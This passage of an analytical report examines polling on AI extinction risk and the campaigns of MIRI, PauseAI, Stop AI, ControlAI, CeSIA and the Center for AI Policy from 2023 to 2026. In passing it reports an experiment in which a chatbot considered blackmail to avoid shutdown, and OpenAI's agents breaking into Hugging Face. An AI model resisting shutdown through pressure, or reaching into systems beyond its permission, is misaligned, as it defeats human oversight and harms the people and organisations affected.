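The most common complaint about such polls is that the question itself creates the worry. YouGov's own data support this. In the second poll of April 2023, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, slightly fewer than were concerned about AI ending it. This is illogical, because the first category includes the second. YouGov attributed the result to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific scenario more plausible than a general one that includes it. Similarly, when YouGov asked about technology as a whole, 41% were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 45% for AI alone in the 2026 survey, though the two samples were different. A quarter of respondents in 2023 were concerned about alien invasion, which roughly indicates how many people will express concern about almost any extinction scenario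 a pollster names.

A constant bias doesn't affect a trend. If naming AI adds ten points to every reading, the difference between readings stays the same. But this holds only if the pollster also keeps the surrounding questions the same, and YouGov did not. In March 2024, the extinction question came straight after one about whether AI would become more intelligent than people. In March 2025, it followed questions about 15 harms and job losses. In April 2026, it followed questions about AI content that encourages people to hurt themselves and about who should decide on the use of deadly force, which could easily darken a respondent's mood.

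YouGov had tested for this kind of effect, at least informally. After criticism of its first poll in April 2023, it removed the question about superhuman intelligence and moved the one about a pause later. It also asked first about extinction in general, added the other eight causes, and asked about concern only if people had not called extinction by AI impossible. The total was again 46%. This is reassuring, but YouGov changed so much at once that some changes could have raised the figure while others lowered it.

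Wording is a more serious problem than order. Rethink Priorities pointed out that "how concerned are you about the possibility" can ask at least three things: how likely people think the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible but would be terrible can honestly choose "very concerned". YouGov's question also has no time limit, so it includes people thinking of the distant future. Rethink Priorities therefore asked about likelihood and daily worry separately and set deadlines of ten and 50 years, which is why its figures are so much lower.

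Other answers suggest that some respondents have no settled view. Android Central (2025) reported on a YouGov poll for Yahoo in which most Americans thought AI would probably destroy humanity one day, yet 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Both could be true, but warnings about extinction usually assume that AI will become smarter than people. Similarly, in YouGov's repeated surveys, concern about extinction rose by eight points between March 2025 and April 2026, while the share who thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so fell from 60% to 54%. People may have been expressing a general dislike of AI rather than belief in the advocates' argument. In its 2025 wave, Rethink Priorities found that people who agreed that AI poses severe dangers also tended to agree with statements about bias and privacy, even when the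 statements contrasted those problems with more speculative harms. It interpreted this as a sign of a broad tendency to worry about AI.

Question wording can also change the measured support for a policy. YouGov's first poll mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the pause letter, and 69% supported a six-month pause. Its second poll randomly assigned respondents to three versions of the question. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the original wording and 60% with arguments from both sides. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but each group had only about 330 people if the company divided them evenly, so the test would probably have missed a five-point difference. Rethink Priorities mentioned only "some" technology leaders, gave the opposing view and offered a neutral option, and it found 51% in favor. Support exceeded opposition in every version,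 though it ranged from 51% to 69%.

Sponsors have an interest in that choice, as rival polls on SB 1047 showed in 2024. Suspicion is reasonable when an advocacy group publishes a single poll with its own wording, but there is less reason for it with the series here. Pew takes no position on AI policy, and YouGov published results that undercut the alarm as readily as results that supported it. Rethink Priorities has the closest ties to the movement that raised the alarm, but its estimates were among the lowest.

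## Public campaigns for a pause or a shutdown

Many Americans worried about AI in 2024 but didn't think about it much, so anyone who wanted to keep the risk visible had to keep bringing it up. Public campaigners settle on a blunt demand, such as "Pause AI", and repeat it through protests, books, open letters or videos. They hope that journalists or online creators will cover these, and that some of the audience will then put pressure on officials or companies. A campaign can fail at any stage. The organizers may not finish the book, the press may stay away from the protest, or millions of people may watch an interview and never contact a legislator.

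In 2024, MIRI and PauseAI stalled at different stages. MIRI had decided what to demand but spent the year hiring and published little. The international press covered PauseAI's protests, but the crowds were tiny and the governments it addressed did not do what it asked.

### MIRI's year of preparation

MIRI's communications strategy, which Gretta Duleba published in May 2024, summed up the institute's demand for a worldwide halt as "Shut it Down". As a less dramatic step, she asked governments and laboratories to install an "off-switch", meaning controls on computing power, and procedures for using them, that would let officials halt dangerous development if they decided to.

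Duleba feared that the legislative process would reduce any strong proposal to an ineffective compromise. She thought legislators would hold out for strong laws only if they believed that the technology would otherwise kill everyone, including their own children. She also thought that audiences had grown numb to political messaging and could tell when somebody was manipulating them. MIRI might lose some invitations in the short term by being blunt, but she expected its reputation for honesty to survive.

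The plan relied on two kinds of content. "Rock" content, such as a website or a book, should stay useful for years, while "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts, responds to the news and soon disappears. Duleba imagined someone who hears about the danger on a talk show, looks up MIRI, reads its book and then subscribes to the newsletter, which regularly brings the subject back. If this worked, it would make passing concern last longer. She saw work to do at almost every stage and decided to start with rock content, where she expected effort to bring the most benefit over time. The planned rock content included a new website, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for the arguments that the book would have to leave out.

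Mitchell Howe, a writer who joined that spring, describes the results in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*. The communications team began the year with two people and hired three more by the end of April. The website missed its planned 2024 launch dates, partly because of trouble with web developers and changes of strategy. Writing the text was the hardest part. MIRI's senior staff knew how clever people close to the field tend to misread its arguments, the new writers had experience with mainstream audiences, and each group doubted that the other's approach would work. Some staff were disappointed by how little the team had published.

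Press demand for interviews with MIRI also "slackened somewhat" in 2024, Howe wrote, after exceeding what MIRI could supply in 2023. He listed three highlights, all featuring Eliezer Yudkowsky: a debate on the philosophy site iai.tv, an appearance on *PBS News Hour*, and a conversation on the specialist show *Machine Learning Street Talk*. Only the PBS program has a general news audience. MIRI wanted a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky but found the job very hard to fill.

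The fall in requests is some of the most direct evidence that journalists lost interest in 2024, although it is one organization's impression and Yudkowsky may have become less of a novelty. MIRI issued too few blunt warnings that year to show much about whether they can hold attention. This kind of campaign is also slow. MIRI began its long projects as media interest was fading, and at the end of the year MIRI (2024) still described the book and the introductory resource as work in progress.

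### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book on 16 September 2025 under a title that stated its full message, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares hoped it would get public figures talking, so that people would no longer feel they had to discuss the subject "in hushed tones", as he put it in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*.

Before the book's launch, MIRI collected endorsements from people outside its circle. A MIRI newsletter listed security expert Bruce Schneier; retired general Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center; Nobel-winning economist Ben Bernanke; and Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear security adviser to President Obama. These endorsements gave journalists who thought Yudkowsky was eccentric another reason to take the book seriously.

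The book entered the *New York Times* bestseller lists at number seven in combined print and e-book nonfiction and number eight in hardcover nonfiction, according to the post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. These ranks are relative to other books on sale at the time and do not show how many copies it sold. MIRI does not seem to have published a total. One supporter put pre-orders at about 5,000 at some point before release, but this is only a rough indication. In its year-end fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) said the cost of producing and promoting the book had far exceeded any income from it.

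The book by Yudkowsky and Soares received much wider coverage than MIRI had in 2024. Its website lists 14 outlets that mentioned it, including CNN, the BBC, NPR, the *Guardian*, Steve Bannon's *War Room* and AARP, the American organization for older people. The two also appeared on *The Ezra Klein Show* and with the YouTube star Hank Green, and MIRI counts millions of views for its interviews. By MIRI's account, journalists were often polarized, some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it, so the list of mentions includes negative coverage.

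Whether bluntness helped is harder to judge. The blogger Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that incrementalists and MIRI both hold their views sincerely, and that each also thinks its own message is better public relations. Incrementalists want to stay on good terms with academia, industry and government, whereas MIRI thinks the public is tired of focus-grouped language. Both could be right about their own audience, because an interviewer needs a guest who will say something startling, and a legislative aide usually needs a proposal the chairman can support.

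MIRI wrote that members of Congress had described the book as a valuable influence on their thinking. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026, according to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders met the authors at MIRI's offices the following month. MIRI had also published a draft treaty alongside the book to give persuaded officials something to work from. MIRI cautioned that it was unclear how much of this interest would lead to action, and that world leaders were a long way from coordinating a response.

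The polls show no clear effect from the book. YouGov's measure of concern about extinction had already recovered by the end of June 2025, more than two months before publication, so the book cannot have caused that recovery. The next reading, in spring 2026, was only two points higher, well within the range of chance. The book may still have influenced the smaller number of people who write about AI or legislate on it, whom Soares most wanted to reach.

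### Twenty protesters and the international press

PauseAI held its main event of 2024 on 13 May, a week before governments met in Seoul for the second AI safety summit. Its stated goal was to persuade the ministers who would attend. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) reported protests in 14 cities, and Gordon's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024) reported them in 13 countries. Gordon found about 20 people outside the British technology ministry in London, and KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause* reported about a dozen outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. If turnout was similar in the other cities, only about 200 people protested worldwide.

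The coverage was remarkable for a protest of 20 people on a side street. Gordon's article in *Time* explained the danger at some length and cited Hinton and Bengio, along with the skeptic Yann LeCun. *Wired* also sent a reporter to London.

Some coverage was unflattering. Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?* quoted a *Wired* story in which protesters chant that they want safe AI, hesitate over when they want it, and hear someone offer "Later?" The San Francisco group had to compete for attention with a new model that OpenAI announced the same day, though the announcement may also have given KQED a reason to run the story. Reporters can also misstate what protesters want. PauseAI wants to stop only the most advanced systems, but the newsletter Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* presented it as opposed to AI in general, and a PauseAI member complained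 to the newsletter.

The final stage, pressure on decision-makers, did not work in Seoul. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported lower attendance and somewhat less news coverage than at Bletchley Park. The summit helped spread AI safety institutes among democratic countries, but it did not produce the treaty that PauseAI wanted. PauseAI's best claim to influence dates from a year earlier. It had set out to persuade one government to organize a summit, and PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* points out that the British government announced one just five weeks after the first PauseAI protest. The timing does not prove that the protest led to the summit, and much better-known warnings from that spring, such as FLI's pause letter, are likelier causes than a protest by a new group.

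Campaigners don't regard a small crowd as a failure. After a San Francisco protest in October 2023, one participant guessed in the comments on *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* that 2,000 to 3,000 passersby had noticed it, but was unsure what that achieved. Another replied that most people hear the message later, through shared pictures and videos. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI's American branch, explains the low turnout less hopefully, saying that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

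A PauseAI protest in London drew a few dozen people in the summer of 2025, and a march there in February 2026 drew about 300 at its peak and 500 over the day by the organizers' count, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. PauseAI organized the march with a new group, Pull the Plug, and many marchers were worried about data centers, artists' livelihoods or the power of technology companies. The growth is therefore weak evidence that more people were protesting about extinction risk.

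A narrower demand can also attract people. In March 2026, marchers at Stop the AI Race in San Francisco asked the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to a pause if all the others credibly did the same. The novelist Robin Sloan joined because the demand was clear and the companies could conceivably meet it. He wrote in *Stop AI march* that a march against AI in general would not have interested him. Even so, the turnout was between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

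### Confrontation and the radical flank

Two activists started Stop AI in 2024 because they wanted to use civil disobedience and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Elmore told Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that she had "kicked them out" of her group. In October, Stop AI announced a sit-in to blockade the gate of OpenAI's office. Its members expected to be arrested, planned to return after each release, and intended to argue in court that they had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. The plan needed very few people, since arrests and trials can make news without a crowd.

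Stop AI's campaign depended on the public taking the group seriously. In its announcement, the group put the probability that human-level AI would cause extinction above 99%. One sympathetic reader warned the organizers that people would compare this with what experts say and dismiss the group. Nobody seems to have measured how much press coverage Stop AI got in 2024.

Social scientists call the confrontational part of a movement its radical flank. It can help moderate groups by drawing attention to an issue and making the moderates' demands look reasonable, or it can harm them if the public blames the whole movement. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, has looked for both effects. In 2025, it concluded that most AI safety advocacy was "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy", and that social movements could put useful pressure on companies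 and governments.

Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote that report, gave the example of Insulate Britain in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. The group blocked major roads in 2021 to demand that the government pay for home insulation. The public disliked the blockades, and Insulate Britain declared that its direct action had failed to achieve its goals. But Social Change Lab concluded from its research that the protests greatly raised the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups made progress and the government changed some of its policies. If that is right, a protest can draw attention to an issue even while it makes the protesters unpopular.

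The example is a limited guide to AI. Energy prices in Britain also rose steeply that winter, which would have drawn attention to insulation even without the roadblocks. A government can also fund insulation a little at a time, so moderate groups had an easy compromise to offer. A worldwide halt to AI development leaves less room for compromise, although safety testing and transparency laws might serve as one. Nobody has yet documented a confrontational AI protest helping a moderate group win a policy.

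Others were confrontational but stayed within the law. In 2025, a handful of activists in the Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He had found a one-day PauseAI protest too easy to ignore and thought that pressuring a company meant turning up every day and "being annoying". He took the press and online attention he got as a sign that the public was already on his side.

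The harm to moderates is better documented. The Center for AI Safety hired the broadcaster John Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the right response to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the wording. In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place after callers told police that a cofounder of Stop AI had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

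The most serious case came on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and a blog in his name had discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. PauseAI again condemned the attack. Industry figures, including senior OpenAI executive Chris Lehane, blamed the "doomers" and their rhetoric. Anton Leicht had already warned that a popular movement would lead people to associate reasonable organizations with "perceived crackpot protesters".

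Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that warning the public about existential stakes does not reliably radicalize people. Climate activists have given such warnings for decades, and oil executives have not faced the violence one would expect if it did. Organized politics may also give angry people something better to do. This is plausible, but there have been too few incidents to test it. A campaign can expel members who break its rules, as PauseAI did, but it cannot control who reads a book.

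The attack had no obvious effect on general opinion. Two months later, Pew's measure of unease about AI was slightly higher than the year before. But Pew's question does not mention extinction or activists, and YouGov's latest survey on extinction ended eight days before the attack, so neither would show a loss of sympathy for the campaigners.

### Paying creators

Since 2025, some groups have reached people without relying on the press by paying people who already have an audience. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that also briefs legislators, received just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator received 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

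A sponsor can also buy videos when there is little news, whereas campaigners in 2024 depended on journalists who were losing interest. FLI's planned $100,000 a month for creators comes to $1.2 million a year, about a sixth of the $7.1 million MIRI expected to spend on all its work in 2025. MIRI has moved in the same direction, with plans to produce less new material in 2026, help other people use its existing material for their own audiences, and respond faster to the news.

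The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in the Bay Area, trains creators instead of buying single videos. The dozen or so fellows who finished in spring 2026 had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Workplace automation counted toward that, so a fellow could complete the program without discussing extinction. Its founder, Akshyae Singh, thinks the catastrophic risks are simple enough for his parents to understand, and that people in the field make them unintelligible.

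A video's view count is a poor measure of how well its warning persuades, because views can depend on the packaging. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which Anthropic's chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. It drew few views until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, using a detail from the same research paper, and it then reached 10 million. Paid creators also don't necessarily endorse the message. Green told the Inquirer that he leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

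No published study seems to have tested whether people who watch these videos are still worried a month later or do anything about it. A researcher could show the videos to a random half of a group and question everyone again after several weeks, which would cost much less than the videos do.

### The danger of polarization

The objection that seems to worry campaigners most is that publicity could make AI risk a partisan issue. Felix de Simone, an organizer at PauseAI US who used to work in environmental policy, said that climate change became polarized in the United States and that his group must avoid the same outcome "at all costs". PauseAI US therefore uses bipartisan messages and welcomes anyone who supports a pause, whatever their worry about AI.

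The campaigners have so far done well at attracting support across party lines. Endorsements for MIRI's book ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. After Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders all endorsed a declaration of AI policy priorities, FLI's head of communications boasted that AI was the only issue on which the four were fighting for the same thing. The declaration's demands included accountability for AI companies, and its supporters did not necessarily believe that AI could cause human extinction.

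Opinion on AI risk may be dividing along a different line, between people who want to restrain the industry and people who want to help it grow. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, said that money going to the opposing camps had led policymakers either to embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, to push back against it. She thinks this weakened the response to AI's effects on civil rights. The industry has more to spend. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by investors and AI executives, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, and Transformer reported in 2026 that it claimed to have raised $140 million. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI.

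Campaigners reply that industry lobbyists and politicians would have fought over AI anyway, and that silence would have let them define the issue. The timing partly supports them, since the industry's big political spending followed a year in which MIRI published little and PauseAI's protests drew crowds of 20. In 2024 the industry had fiercely opposed SB 1047, a bill that came from inside lobbying. But Leicht also worries that a badly run popular movement could lose what he considers AI safety's main assets, its credibility with experts and the public's vague support for regulation.

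## Lobbying governments from inside

An inside lobbyist depends on her reputation among officials. She asks for a meeting, makes herself useful, and sends a short memo or a few lines of draft text. If an official adopts either, it comes out under the official's name, and voters and journalists have no reason to connect it with her.

### From a meeting to an official text

A founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, estimates that 70% of its work is invisible to outsiders and consists of private memos and letters to a single policymaker. The founder says newcomers tend to use a "bazooka", arriving with urgent talking points and treating the meeting as their only chance. An experienced lobbyist starts as a "useful assistant", finding out what the official is working on that month and sending notes about it, even if it isn't the lobbyist's main concern. Weeks or months later, the official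 may call with a question closer to the danger the lobbyist worries about, and by then trusts the lobbyist's answer.

CeSIA's clearest example is the Hiroshima AI Process, a reporting scheme started by the G7 governments in which companies publicly answer a list of questions. While working on the list, CeSIA made sure it included questions about whistleblower protection and the point at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable. People who read a company's answers can't tell who suggested the questions.

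Blunt lobbying does less damage in a legislature, where a lobbyist who puts off one member has hundreds left, than in a ministry, where perhaps three or four people matter and they all know one another. CeSIA concentrates on the executive because the president dominates AI policy in France and most of the relevant legislation comes from the European Union. ControlAI has concentrated on legislators in Britain, where prime ministers come from Parliament and backbenchers can force a government to act. CeSIA may lose its access when a government changes, which is a drawback of its approach.

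Companies compete for the same meetings and get most of them. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the same CeSIA founder, cites a count of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The founder also expects little from any single conversation. In one experiment, ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective forms of persuasion measured, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. That is enough to make some opponents slightly less opposed, and a minister's chief of staff also has twenty other priorities competing for attention.

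### Whether to mention extinction

Lobbyists can work in private and still be blunt about catastrophic risk, as the Center for AI Policy was in Washington. ControlAI is also blunt, and it publishes a running count of its briefings. Many other groups are discreet about both the risk and their lobbying.

CeSIA's founder found that members of many think tanks talked freely about existential risk in private, but almost all of these think tanks obscured it in public. About ten civil society organizations, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. They wanted to start a dialogue with officials and feared that an official who disagreed about one risk would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, declined to sign, and sent its own submission that named the risks.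 It had earlier removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which the founder now regrets.

The same essay reports a search of 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance. "Cyber" appears in 518 of them, "superintelligence" (AI that far surpasses people) in 15 and "takeover" in one. Most of the organizations that wrote them probably never worried about extinction, so the search shows how rare the subject is in such forums rather than how much groups censor themselves.

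Lobbyists can reasonably leave out catastrophic risk when the case for a measure does not depend on it. An official can support incident reporting without believing that AI might kill everyone. Leaving out the risk is more dangerous when a law needs vigorous enforcement, because officials who have never heard the main reason for a rule have less cause to fight a company over it. The founder who wrote the essay thinks that, for this reason, the EU's AI Act could end up with no meaningful penalties.

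### What governments adopted and what lasted

The table lists the main national and international measures of the period. The executive order and the first institutes date from late 2023, but most of the work under them took place in 2024. Safety groups lobbied for several of these measures, though officials, companies and other campaigners also shaped them.

| Measure | What it required | Did it name catastrophic risk? | What happened in 2025 and 2026 |
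| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | Developers of the largest models had to report training runs and safety-test results to the government | In part: it covered weapons of mass destruction and models that evade human control, but not extinction | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| AI safety institutes in the UK, the US and elsewhere | Nothing compulsory; companies agreed to let the institutes test models | Yes, in their research on biological and cyber misuse and on loss of control | The British and American institutes continued under new names |
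| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies promised to publish limits on severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model that they could not keep within them | As "severe risks", without extinction | Some companies published by the deadline of February 2025 and others did not; the promises never became binding |
| Senate roadmap, May 2024 | Nothing; it asked committees to consider legislation and proposed $32 billion a year for research | In part: it asked committees to assess the risks of AI as capable as people | No comprehensive law had followed by December 2026 |
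| Federal bills on frontier AI, 2024 | Some would have given the American institute a basis in law; one, led by Senator Mitt Romney, would have created an office to review the largest models | Romney's bill covered biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats | All lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Yes: its preamble mentions loss of control and models that copy themselves | In force; the duties began to apply in August 2025 |

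Both the executive order and the AI Act mentioned loss of human control, but only the Act survived, so the wording on risk doesn't explain which measures lasted. A president can revoke an order alone on his first day, whereas amending the Act takes a majority of the European Parliament and agreement among the member states. The institutes were also easy to abolish, but governments that cared less about catastrophe still found them useful for testing models. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that lobbyists who want a result to outlast an election should aim for legislation.

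Legislation is also the hardest thing to get in Washington. By December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws, a change from 2025, when Congress considered a moratorium on such laws.

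A more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence. It would also pause training runs above 10²⁵ computing operations, the level at which the EU Act presumes systemic risk, until a new Department of AI had written safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill went to committee, and the Trump administration's executive order rules out mandatory licensing before release.

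### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy opened in Washington in 2023 to promote legislation strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction. Its proposed licensing regime for developers included independent auditors, hardware security and emergency powers for the government. Each year it also proposed smaller measures that Congress might pass. For 2025, these were whistleblower protection, better cybersecurity and a requirement that companies plan for risks from their most advanced models.

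The center counted 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years. It did not publish the number of offices, which would be below 406 if it met with any office more than once. It also held eight briefings that reached more than 150 staff members, and it invited AI safety teams to demonstrate dangerous AI behavior to officials such as Representative Bill Foster. Its director estimated that an average congressional staffer could spare 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so one meeting might have taken all of that time.

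In three cases, an office accepted the center's edits to a draft bill. That is about one accepted set of edits for every 135 meetings, although the center had other goals in those meetings too. Among other changes, the edits gave a safety office more powers and protected the financial independence of safety officials. The center also publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed endorser of one bill, on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could help someone make a pathogen. Representative Tom Kean Jr., whom the center had endorsed, later wrote to AI chief executives in language close to that of its candidate survey.

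These are plausible signs of influence, and unusually specific ones for this kind of work, but they don't show that a safer law resulted. One former staff member concedes that nobody knows what effect the center had. Even a popular idea can be far from adoption. CeSIA's founder notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned DNA screening, but the United States has not made it compulsory.

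The center closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. People who knew the funders blamed the center's own mistakes. It had hired too quickly, some staff did not suit their jobs, and disagreements over direction contributed to the departure of two founding team members. Its defenders replied that donors to AI safety expected too much of advocacy groups and preferred research, which can waste money but rarely makes an issue partisan. A former staff member guessed that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the field's roughly $800 million in annual spending, or 2.5%, with a plausible range of 1% to 15%. American tax law also makes fundraising harder, since donors cannot deduct gifts to groups that mainly lobby and many foundations cannot fund them.

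The Survival and Flourishing Fund backed the center more than once, so at least one donor with inside knowledge thought it was worth funding. But other advocacy groups survived under the same tax rules and with the same cautious donors, so the center's own mistakes probably made some difference.

Licensing returned without the center when one of the three bills of December 2026, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, proposed requiring federal approval before a company released an advanced model. Nobody has shown that the center's drafts influenced Schiff. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, which probably gave senators a stronger reason to act than a memo from two years earlier.

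### ControlAI's count of British supporters

ControlAI asks every parliamentarian it briefs to sign a short public statement, so its results are easier to count than the Center for AI Policy's. Leticia García Martínez, a ControlAI policy advisor, gave most of the early briefings.

| Date | Briefings | Public supporters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2024 to mid-May 2025 | More than 70 parliamentarians | One in three of those briefed |
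| September 2024 to February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings | More than 100 |
| By 5 May 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125 |

The first row comes from *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), and the second from *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez). The third comes from an assessment by members of Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped found. The assessment discloses this conflict of interest, and ControlAI commented on a draft. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports that about 48.5% of the parliamentarians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

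If the 48.5% applies to all 160 meetings, about 78 people signed because of a briefing or soon after one. The other 47 or so signed by email or had decided before the meeting. The assessment attributes only five to ten supporters to emails from constituents. According to García Martínez, another reason people signed was that, after the first 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began to introduce their colleagues, and members found it easier to sign alongside people they trusted.

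The briefings also seem to have become more effective, with a success rate of one in three in the first 70 meetings (about 23 people) and roughly 60% in the next 90 (about 55 people). The second figure is a rough estimate because some of the meetings may have been follow-ups. García Martínez acknowledges that sexualized deepfakes and visible progress in AI also made parliamentarians more receptive. The rate may not hold for the average MP, since those who agreed to a 45-minute briefing had some interest or at least some time.

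The assessment compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others, including the push for a referendum on EU membership and the campaign that led to the Climate Change Act, and ranked its recruitment speed at or near the top. ControlAI gained roughly 94 parliamentarians a year, against about 45 for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law. But ControlAI's rate is measured from December 2024, and counting from September, when García Martínez began asking for signatures, lowers it to about 75 a year. The total also includes 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and about as many peers as MPs, so about 46 of the supporters are MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. The referendum campaign signed up 87 MPs in a year, though it began with a sympathetic press and the support of a majority of voters.

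The statement gathered 125 signatures, although staff and MPs who saw an early version had predicted that nobody would sign anything with "extinction" in it. However, an MP could sign without believing that AI might kill everyone, because the text attributes that worry to Nobel Prize winners, scientists and chief executives, who "have stated" that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Signatories themselves endorse the claim that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

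In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, defined success as official recognition of the threat, with guardrails, and "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence, but its leading ally's first wish could conceivably bring more companies into the race.

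The campaign then moved from signatures to parliamentary action. In January 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" and thanked ControlAI for its help with his speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped him word the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties supported it. Because these links are public, ControlAI has given up the usual secrecy of inside lobbying but gained a record that outsiders can check. Politicians who sign take some risk of ridicule.

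In September, Sobel introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent AI. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralize or get around human authorities. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. By May, 93 had signed the milder statement, but ControlAI had more time to collect those names.

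The government called the bill the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that the government also rejected an emergency "kill switch", and that bills without its backing rarely become law. Parliament scheduled the next debate for 13 November 2026.

ControlAI has therefore gained much more visibility than policy change. The Torchbearer assessment cites industry's greater access to ministers as one reason. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, British ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The technology ministry met with industry almost nine times as often as with everyone else combined. ControlAI has many backbench supporters, but ministers decide which bills get time in Parliament.

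### Who gets the credit for invisible work

CeSIA's founder guesses that about 90% of policy work inside administrations is largely invisible. If so, comparisons between strategies favor public campaigners, because reports, open letters and interviews leave a record, unlike phone calls to advisers. Donors might then underfund the more effective work. Some programs train people to do this work from inside government, and fellowships such as Horizon and Talos have placed a few people in relevant institutions.

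A critic who also works on AI policy in France replied that credit is very hard to assign, and that CeSIA probably did not cause the successes the founder had partly attributed to it. The founder largely conceded that credit is hard to assign. CeSIA claims credit only for items that outsiders can check now or soon, such as its amendments to the Hiroshima questions, its contribution to a UNESCO draft on red lines, and an opinion poll.

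The critic's second objection was that mistakes in private work go uncorrected, because nobody reviews a foolish memo the way journalists attack a foolish press release. If only three or four people in a government matter, one careless organization could spoil access for all the others without anyone finding out why. A trusted adviser also has a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects, and so could end up protecting the relationship instead of conveying the danger.

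Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI has challenged CeSIA's practice of measuring its success by how often official documents cite its recommendations. Officials tend to cite what they already find acceptable, so a high count may mean that the lobbyist has adapted to the government. This is a serious problem with the measure, though CeSIA says that it added the Hiroshima questions, which partly answers the objection. Lobbyists could test their influence more strictly by depositing dated memos with a third party and publishing them after a few years. Researchers could then compare the memos with the final texts, though they couldn't tell whether an official would have written the same thing anyway.

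### Was the policy window too small?

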